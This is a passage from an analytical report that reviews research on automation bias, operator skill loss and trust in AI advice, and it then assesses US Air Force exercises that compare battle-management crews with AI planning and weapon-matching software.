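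Overload also damages awareness, because the operator has more alerts, options or explanations than they have time to read. Giving the software more of the work may relieve overload but leave the operator with too little to do and out of the loop.

### Taking over from a machine

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. One engine was gradually failing, but the autopilot compensated with the rudder and the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot failed, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

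Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make or recommend choices. After the program failed, people with poor awareness took longer to decide. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had while the program was working. One reason may be that making a choice requires more understanding of the situation than watching a program choose.

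Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty students tried to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. They could not eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy. Depending on the arrangement, the computer could help to think of strategies, choose one or carry it out.

Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the plan and the computer only helped carry it out. They did considerably worse by hand, and also worse when the computer helped with planning. The match-effectors tools divide the work in almost the opposite way, with the software proposing the options and the battle manager picking one.

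### Too many options

The students in that experiment dealt with fewer boxes when the computer also proposed strategies than when they planned alone. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) seems to report the same experiment. It found that people and computers proposing options together did worse than either did alone. Kaber and Endsley suggest that the students may have been overloaded. The out-of-the-loop problem is a less likely explanation, because these students were still helping to make the plans.

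Explanations can also overload people. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, warns that people deciding in real time may not be able to study the reasons behind every recommendation. However, displays that give reasons helped in some military planning experiments.

Fewer alerts or a shorter list of options should help an overloaded crew, but probably won't help one that is out of the loop, because that crew has stopped following the situation and needs a reason to start again.

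### An aid that is usually right

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge going into the red.

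Half the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to do. It gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average number of events each group got right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
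| 12 events with a wrong prompt or none | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students who had the aid missed 41% of events when it gave no prompt, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid followed its wrong prompts 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Overall, the aid still helped. This is augmentation but barely synergy, because the students did only slightly better than the 88 correct events they would have got by obeying every prompt. They corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but also got five of the correctly prompted events wrong.

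Whether the aid was worth having depends on how much harm each error does. Students with the aid got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six fewer of the 12 events on which it failed. If an error on one of those 12 did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary event, the students would have been better off without the aid. Shooting down an airliner does far more than 1.8 times as much harm as choosing a slightly worse missile.

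The students thought the aid missed more events than it did, estimating that it announced about 81% of them when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors of both kinds. Warning people that software can fail may therefore do little good if they still feel that checking is the software's job.

Professionals also make these errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which pilots saw a false engine-fire warning. Before the flight, researchers had reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Almost all of them still shut down the engine, though they later said the warning alone did not justify this. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading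 mammograms.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency, meaning checking automation too little, mainly arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. A battle manager who is talking on the radio while the software ranks weapons has to divide their attention in this way.

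Some people follow an automated aid's wrong advice even after looking at other information. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish people who do not check the other information, people who check it but trust the aid more, and people who look at it without taking it in. A record of which screens an operator opened would identify only the first group.

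### As the machine takes over more of the task

The degree of automation is how much of the work the machine does. Software that matches weapons to targets might:

- gather information, such as radar tracks and the positions of friendly aircraft;
- analyse it, for example by working out which weapons are in range;
- select an action by recommending a weapon;
- carry it out by sending the order.

A 2014 meta-analysis by researchers in Germany and the United States combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated how the rankings correlated with the degree of automation. The average correlations were:

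- 0.51 for routine performance, from 16 experiments;
- −0.34 for performance when people had to take over after a failure, from nine experiments;
- −0.29 for situational awareness, from 11 experiments;
- −0.24 for workload, from 12 experiments, which was just short of statistical significance.

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

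The evidence on awareness is the most mixed. As automation increased, awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The correlation between automation and awareness was −0.84 in the experiment by Endsley and Kiris but 0.60 in the one by Endsley and Kaber. The meta-analysis also counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness, although a person can understand a situation and still trust the aid too much.

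The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected actions. The correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and the correlation with performance after a failure fell to −0.90. The researchers concluded that people who no longer choose the action are much more vulnerable when the machine fails. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to take over from the machine is a serious concern.

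This is sensible advice, but the figure of −0.90 comes from only two of the six experiments, both by Manzey's group in Berlin. In one of them, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system, either by hand or with one of three aids. One aid diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and the third also carried them out once the student agreed. Only the students who had used the third aid had trouble taking over. This suggests that letting the machine act may be more dangerous than letting it recommend.

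There is better evidence that wrong information does more harm when an aid also recommends what to do. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, published in 2001, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Pilots with either aid did better than unaided pilots when the aid was right and worse when it was wrong, but wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommendation. Rovira and colleagues found something similar for command and control decisions, where accuracy fell most when an aid that recommended a single best option was wrong.

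A more automated system can make people more careful. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, one aid carried out repairs automatically unless the operator vetoed them. People who used it spent more time checking its diagnoses than those whose aid only recommended repairs, and they did better after the aids failed completely. However, they had a fixed period in which to veto, so they may have been under different time pressure.

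Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Response to Kaber*, doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should learn from studies of real workplaces instead of applying a general rule. However, the pattern also appeared in realistic simulations with expert participants, which is some reason to expect it in military work, even though a headquarters is more complex than a screen of moving boxes.

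### Why higher reliability can make failures worse

Endsley calls one version of this problem the "automation conundrum". The more reliable automation is, and the more it does, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. People have less reason to check a machine that is nearly always right, and fewer chances to practise correcting it.

Suppose a program gives wrong advice in 100 of every 1,000 cases, and the crew catches 80 of those mistakes. An update cuts the mistakes to 10, but the crew has become less careful and catches only 2. Fewer mistakes get through, 8 instead of 20, so the update is worth having. But each mistake is now four times as likely to get through.

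This becomes dangerous if an enemy can cause mistakes. If a new kind of decoy raises the program's error rate back to 100 in every 1,000 cases, a crew that catches only a fifth of the mistakes will miss 80. The crew using the older, less accurate program would have missed 20. A program's long record of reliability in peacetime may therefore leave its crew less prepared for war.

Endsley argues that AI makes the problem worse for several reasons. People struggle to form an accurate idea of how a system works if even its developers don't fully understand it, and the system may change with each update. Fluent answers can hide the signs people normally use to judge information, such as its source and age. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence that confirms it.

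Her claim that AI was "still not that intelligent" is outdated because it rested partly on an early version of ChatGPT. But the conundrum does not depend on AI being weak. If it holds, better models will be harder to supervise when they fail.

People may not notice that they have lost awareness. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% said the car's Autopilot improved their situational awareness, while 45% said it had made them more complacent. Endsley suggests that both may be true. A driver who doesn't have to steer can look around more, but may also stop paying attention. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that studies also disagree about how partly automated driving affects workload.

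### Blaming the wrong adviser

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used a naval game to study how people work out which decision caused a mistake. Twenty-six people each played six games, commanding five aircraft to defend their own carrier and attack an enemy one. Each minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend, and another how many to send to attack. Players had 30 seconds to decide and saw their final score at the end of the game, which lasted up to seven minutes.

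The timing of the defence affected scores most. Players scored higher when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured launching them early and together. After a bad result, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attacks instead, which affected the score less. After very heavy losses, they tended to shift to more cautious strategies.

Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser. They infer this from what players did, but a player who delayed an attack may have wanted to keep aircraft in reserve. Every player also had two advisers and delayed feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether either of these caused the problem. Testing that would require a comparison with players who had one adviser, or who learned the result of each decision immediately.

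Even so, the finding suggests a risk for a staff that uses several AI tools. If one tool misidentifies an aircraft and another recommends a missile to shoot it down, the crew may lose trust in the second tool, even though it worked correctly. People must be able to trace a bad result to the tool that caused it for feedback to help them learn when to trust AI.

### Losing the skill

An operator who has lost track of the situation may be able to catch up in a few minutes, but one who has lost the skill to do the task needs retraining. Skill loss also makes it harder to supervise the AI, because someone who can no longer match weapons to targets unaided will struggle to recognise a bad match.

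Endsley noted in 2023 that researchers had done relatively little work on how AI affects skills. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study compared different patients at different times, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. But if skills did decline, they declined within months among experienced doctors.

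Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers learn to read a battle quickly by making decisions themselves. They fear that relying on AI will erode this skill by taking away the practice. This is plausible, but they present no measurements of commanders' skill. The lost practice may matter most for junior officers, who could come to depend on AI before they have learned to decide without it.

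### Remedies and what they cost in time

The simplest remedy is to leave part of the task to the person. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots under manual control, partial automation and full automation. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided when to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, and they tracked more accurately with either kind of automation than with manual control. However, waiting for a person to make the final decision takes too long for some kinds of missile defence.

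Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as conditions change. In the version that Ballas (1992) describes, the computer takes over one of a pilot's two tasks when the other becomes difficult, and hands it back when the difficulty eases. This reduces overload and gives the pilot regular practice. But the pilot has to catch up each time the task comes back, and Ballas considers it a difficult problem in itself to design a display that makes this easier.

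Periodic manual work follows a similar idea but can run on a fixed schedule. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people flew a simulator and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Midway through three half-hour sessions, some of them took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. Afterwards, they caught more of the automation's failures than people whose automation stayed on throughout. Crews could reasonably spare ten minutes out of 90 on a quiet shift but not during an air raid, so they would have to do the manual work beforehand.

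Practice with an aid that sometimes fails takes up training time. Manzey and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, usually without checking it fully. People who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. In Manzey's own second experiment, a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did. Checking also takes crews time. In the life-support simulation, most checks meant opening two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds, so a thorough check could take up to 40 seconds.

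Telling people to check may not be enough. Skitka ran a further experiment with 144 students, some working in pairs and others alone. Students who learned about the two typical errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.6 of six wrong prompts on average, compared with 3.8 for those with ordinary training. Telling students they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the prompts or giving students a partner. None of these measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no prompt. This is a serious limitation because a crew has no cue to check for a missing recommendation.

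Alberdi (2009), a review of automation bias, warns that organisations favour training and new procedures, although these do not address every cause. For example, a person who looks at a gauge without registering the reading may believe they have followed the procedure.

Asking people for their judgement before they see the AI's answer stops the answer from influencing that judgement, but the doctors who worked this way in the medical studies seldom let the AI correct their mistakes. It can also be slow. If a battle manager takes ten minutes to match weapons to a target unaided, asking for a full answer first uses up all the time the software was meant to save. A crew could limit the delay by asking for a quick judgement on one important point, such as whether the aircraft is hostile, or by requiring a full answer only in a random sample of cases.

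Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose that commanders record the reasoning behind their decisions, appoint people to challenge the AI's advice and keep the means to work without it. Written reasons would also help a staff find out later which tool had misled it. But writing them takes time, and the essay does not estimate how much.

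## Survey experiments on accepting and rejecting AI advice

A crew that learns to check its software more carefully may catch more of the software's mistakes but also reject more of its good advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American researchers who study military technology, designed a task to measure how often people accept bad advice and how often they reject good advice. The task was short enough to give to thousands of people online.

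### Friendly or hostile

Participants learn to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practise on five pictures with no time limit and find out after each one whether they were right. Then they do ten rounds, of which the last five are harder:

1. They have 10 seconds to say whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, or 7 seconds in the harder rounds, where the picture may hide one of the three features completely.
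2. A "team member" gives its own answer. The screen describes this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.
3. They keep their first answer or change it.

In about one round in nine, no advice arrives and the first answer stands.

Whatever the label, the researchers made the advice right in a randomly chosen half of the rounds. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no better than guessing, so ignoring it loses nothing on average. Participants did not know this. The task can therefore show how readily people change their minds, and whether they do so at the right moments, but not how much a good AI would help them.

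### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on what the person had heard about AI, what AI they had used and what they knew about it.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to see its limits. The results seemed to fit. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest background score and rose to 25% before falling to 16% for people with the highest. They conclude that automation bias is greatest among people with a little knowledge of AI.

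However, the curve counts every change of answer, so a person who corrects a mistake on the AI's advice counts the same as one who abandons a right answer. The curve therefore shows who is easiest to persuade, not necessarily who is most biased.

The estimate for the highest scores is also uncertain. The 16% appears to be for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the published coefficients give about 19%, almost the same as for the lowest scores. It is also unclear whether the peak falls among people who know only a little. In the raw averages, it comes near the average score, at about 0.22. Once the model adjusts for factors such as age and education, it comes at about 0.42, and at least three-quarters of participants scored lower than that.

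A smaller result in the appendix is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI were right about 50% of the time when they changed their answers on the AI's advice, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's knowledge of AI rather than teaching it, so those who knew more may have done better because they were more careful or better educated.

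People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got none of the five practice pictures right did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This is sensible, since people who know they are bad at something have more reason to take advice.

### Cadets at West Point

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants in those rounds could check the advice against the picture.

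The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, compared with 45.1% for the public, a difference small enough to be chance.

The cadets also changed their answers more often for an adviser described as well tested (8.5% of the time across all rounds) than for one described as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference (6.5% and 6.1%). Neither label had a significant effect on the young civilians.

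Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. A record of testing is a better reason to trust an adviser than whether it is human. But the well-tested advisers in this experiment were wrong as often as the others, so listening to them more could not have made the cadets more accurate. In a war, listening more to well-tested advisers would help only if the tests had resembled the conditions the crew was facing.

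### What the percentages measure

Kahn and colleagues report several rates, and they are easy to confuse.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Kept their answer after right AI advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
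| Changed their answer after any advice, from the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after any advice, from the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. The design should have produced about 524 such rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the public, very close to the totals in the table. Participants could not make the error of following wrong advice when the advice was right, so the true error rates are about twice as high. The adjusted estimates of 8.3% and 18.2% are better because they use only rounds with wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

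A bigger problem with the rejection figures is that Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer. The totals are too large to include only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant, since advice that is right at random should disagree with people about half the time. The 44.4% figure therefore almost certainly includes many rounds in which a cadet was right, the AI agreed, and the cadet had no reason to change the answer.

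The cadets may have actually rejected roughly half of the right advice that could have helped them. About 258 of their 516 rounds should have had right advice, and they kept their answers in 229 of those, so they switched in about 29. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, the right advice contradicted them in only about 59 rounds, and they rejected it in about half of these. But if a dozen more or fewer rounds had right advice, the rejection rate could be from about a third to 70%.

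After seeing the advice, the public changed 143 right answers to wrong ones but only about 78 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points. The cadets changed 20 right answers to wrong ones and about 29 wrong answers to right ones, a difference too small to establish whether the advice helped them. Bad advice did the cadets little or no harm overall, which may be the most encouraging result in the study.

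### Does training explain the difference?

The study compared one group of cadets with one group of civilians, who differed in many ways besides training, so it did not test the effect of training. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) still reported it as good news about training. West Point does teach all its cadets about AI, and it made people and machines its theme for the 2024–25 academic year.

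The civilians took the survey in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of that year. By May 2025, many young people had seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer, whether or not they had military training. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on technical knowledge, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. Identifying the aircraft does not depend on technical knowledge, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm does.

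The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right. The civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept an answer from an adviser who is supposed to have some training, so some of the civilians' apparent automation bias may have been reasonable.

Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less often. This weakens the argument that skill explains the gap, but a practice score based on five pictures is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

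The adjusted results also count against the training explanation. If the cadets did better because they had learned about AI, people with more AI background should have followed wrong advice less often, but the analysis found no sign of this. Something else about the cadets may have protected them, such as their general military training, the academy's selective admissions or how seriously they took the survey. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did received a small amount of course credit.

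Cadets who do well on this task might still miss a threat that the software fails to flag. Every question in the task is about an aircraft on the screen, so the task cannot measure this kind of automation bias. In Skitka's flight-simulator experiments, extra training did not reduce such errors.

Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training "could be effective", which is more cautious than the headline. He also said the cadets' training was probably not typical of the US military. A proper test of training would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course now or later, and give both groups the aircraft task after the first group finishes the course and before the second group starts it.

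### What rejecting good advice costs

Accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice can both lead to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile system's automation, and crews' habit of relying on it, contributed to three deaths. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

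Rejecting good advice also limits what a team can achieve. In the earlier example, a battle manager is right 75% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Even if the battle manager never follows wrong advice, they must accept at least 47% of the correct advice that contradicts them to match the AI alone. If they accept less, synergy is impossible, however good they are at catching the AI's mistakes.

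A better AI leaves less room for a person to improve on it. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a battle manager who catches every mistake has to accept 84% of the right advice to match it. A habit of sticking to one's first answer does little harm with a poor adviser but a lot with a very good one.

The rough estimates for the cadets come close to the limit. If the battle manager accepts half of the right advice, as the cadets may have done, and a tenth of the wrong advice, the team is right 84.5% of the time, just below the AI's 85%. Rejecting most of the wrong advice is therefore not enough to make the team better than the AI alone. Real crews would probably accept more advice from an AI with a good record, whereas the cadets never learned during the ten rounds how often their advisers were right.

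Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two errors may need separate remedies, since whatever made the cadets less likely to accept bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice. The finding about good advice is uncertain because of how the study counted rejections. Armed forces still have good reason to measure both errors, because a course that teaches only scepticism could reduce one while increasing the other.

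### When the decision is a strike

People may behave differently when they imagine killing someone than when they identify pictures in a survey, where a mistake hurts nobody. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of an AI system for choosing targets. The researchers found algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

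Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. He says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

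The Israeli study is in one way a better test of algorithm aversion than the West Point study, because its comparison with human officers isolates the effect of the advice's source. A West Point cadet who kept an answer may have distrusted the AI or may just have been confident. The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost alike, and the higher stakes in the Israeli study may explain why its participants did not.

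But people who approve fewer strikes when an AI recommends them than when a human does may still show automation bias, because they could be approving too many of both. It is also unclear whether the participants were wrong to be more reluctant, because a proposed strike, unlike an aircraft in a picture, may have no agreed right answer. The effect of the extra detail is hard to judge for the same reason. It may have helped people evaluate the AI's recommendations or just reassured them.

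### Officers' trust in AI

Other surveys instead measure how much officers say they trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute reports nearly 100 usable responses. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a powerful enemy and rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5.

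The descriptions varied at random in nine ways, such as how precise the technology was and how much control people had over it. On a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, average trust was:

- 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise;
- 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous;
- 0.67 under international regulation, and almost the same under US regulation;
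- 0.47 when the technology caused the most civilian deaths.

Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. A higher death toll lowered trust by about 0.31 compared with the lowest.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But a weapon can work as designed and still kill many civilians, and an officer cannot judge from regulation whether a particular recommendation is right. The ratings therefore seem to mix trust in the technology with approval of how it would be used. The article is about strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but the officers read about technology used on the battlefield and received no advice to accept or reject.

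In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warns, as the title indicates, that officers may also approve technologies "that they don't trust". An officer might do so because a superior wants the system or because the alternative is worse. Staff at a headquarters could then all be authorised to use a tool but ignore its advice.

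The West Point study illustrates the gap between attitudes and behaviour. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of the civilians. Yet when identifying an aircraft, the cadets changed their answers for an AI about as often as for a human analyst.

In November 2023, Lushenko gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which trains future officers at universities across the United States. According to the Modern War Institute article, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets, by contrast, seldom followed wrong advice. The two groups differed in both their training and their tasks, since the ROTC cadets rated imaginary technologies while the West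 Point cadets had to decide whether to change an answer.

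## Military exercises that compared crews and AI tools

Military exercises are closer to real work than surveys are, because trained crews use working software in a simulated battle. The US Air Force began a series of these exercises, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in Las Vegas in April 2025. The match-effectors experiment that July was the second in the series.

In these exercises, software has produced recommendations and plans far faster than crews working without it. There is much less evidence that crews make better decisions with it, because the published accuracy figures measure the software's answers, not what crews decided after seeing them.

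### How the exercises work

The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Each 2025 DASH event dealt with one of those 13.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* describes how the exercises run. Battle managers first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases, while programmers watch. The programmers then spend up to two weeks writing software to help with the chosen decision. They test it in more simulated battles and revise it based on the battle managers' comments. Finally, the battle managers use the software in a similar scenario.

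The crews do the unaided run first, so practice could explain part of any improvement. They have also spent days explaining to programmers how they make the decision, which may sharpen their thinking. The Air Force cannot reverse the order because the software doesn't exist at the start, but it could have some crews do the final scenario without the software.

The table shows what each event tested and whose performance the published figures describe. MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, is the successor that links several tools.

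| | Task for the software | Crews | Speed figures describe | Accuracy figures describe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out what actions to take | US and Canadian | Crews with software | Software |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a target | US | Software | Software |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan an operation | US, Canadian and British | Software | Software |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | Crews with software (one captain's estimate) | None published |

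In DASH 1, four companies and a team of Air Force programmers wrote software to work out which actions, such as attacking an enemy unit or resupplying a friendly one, were possible, permitted and desirable. Henley reports that crews with the software decided in a seventh of the time, on average. Practice alone probably doesn't explain such a large gain, which is the clearest official measurement of a human-AI team in the series.

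The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews working alone and found three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* presents this as more decisions with no loss of quality. But if the error rate was the same, the software also produced about three times as many wrong answers, which someone has to weed out.

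### Ten plans in eight seconds

In DASH 2, the software recommended weapons in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as crews working alone, according to the Department of War. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At one second per solution, a battle manager would need more than 100 minutes to read one tool's output from that hour. Crews can look only at the top of the ranked list, so the accuracy of the first few options matters much more than the total number.

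Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that leads the series, gave other figures in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Crews took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was therefore about 120 times as fast overall, or about 400 times as fast per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times as fast as the crews.

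These figures may describe different tools or different ways of timing them. None of them measures how long a crew takes to reach a decision with the software's help, which is what a commander would care about. The Air Force should have that figure, because the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the software.

The accounts of accuracy also differ. The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people. It also said that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Claude said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor.

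Both accounts could be true if the crews also made many mistakes. But crews and software can have the same error rate and still make different errors. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the exercises, told DefenseScoop that some tools gave wrong answers because the Air Force had not supplied weather data. A person would think of the weather automatically. Such differences could let a team do better than either the crew or the software alone, as long as the crew notices the problem. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

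Claude concluded that a person will have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Suppose 70% of the software's options are sound, and a battle manager goes down the list and takes the first one they approve. If they approve 90% of the sound options and 40% of the unsound ones, the chosen option will be sound 84% of the time, compared with 70% if they always took the top option without checking. They would check 1.3 options on average, which would take less than three minutes at two minutes each.

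A list has an advantage here over a single recommendation, because a battle manager who wrongly rejects a sound option loses some time but can take the next one. With only one recommendation, they would have to fall back on their own judgement. However, the calculation assumes that the options fail independently. If the software does not account for the weather, one bank of cloud could make every option near the top of the list unsound, and a battle manager who keeps going down the list will eventually approve an unsound one.

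Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's programmes for battle-management technology, suggested keeping the uses of AI narrow at first, so that operators have a good sense of what the answer should look like and can notice when the AI's answer is wrong (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In DASH 3, the Air Force gave crews much broader problems.

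### When software made better plans than crews

In DASH 3, crews and software had to produce whole plans for tasks such as carrying out an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a Navy ship drifting without power. Six companies and a team from the host squadron supplied the software.

In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that crews took around 19 minutes and that 48% of their courses of action were viable and tactically valid. The software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid. Richards and Arrington (2026) explain in *The Machine Staff* that a valid plan is essentially one that could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. Such a plan can still fail against an enemy who reacts to it.

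These figures compare the software's output with the crews' output. A three-arm comparison would also need a score for crews who used the software. Without one, DASH 3 cannot show augmentation, let alone synergy. It does show that the best software could make better plans than these crews under these conditions. If that result held more widely, a team could improve on the software alone by at most three percentage points.

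The crews worked with the software's plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the battle managers, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Nguyen seems to have meant that these plans needed finishing, not that one in five was wrong. A plan can therefore count as valid before it is complete, and the time recorded for the software does not include the time a crew needs to finish it.

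The 97% is also the best tool's score, while the 48% appears to be an average for all the crews. The best of several scores tends to exaggerate performance, because luck usually helps produce the top score. Suppose six tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and judges rate 30 plans from each. The top score would typically be about 93%. Luck cannot explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, but it would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

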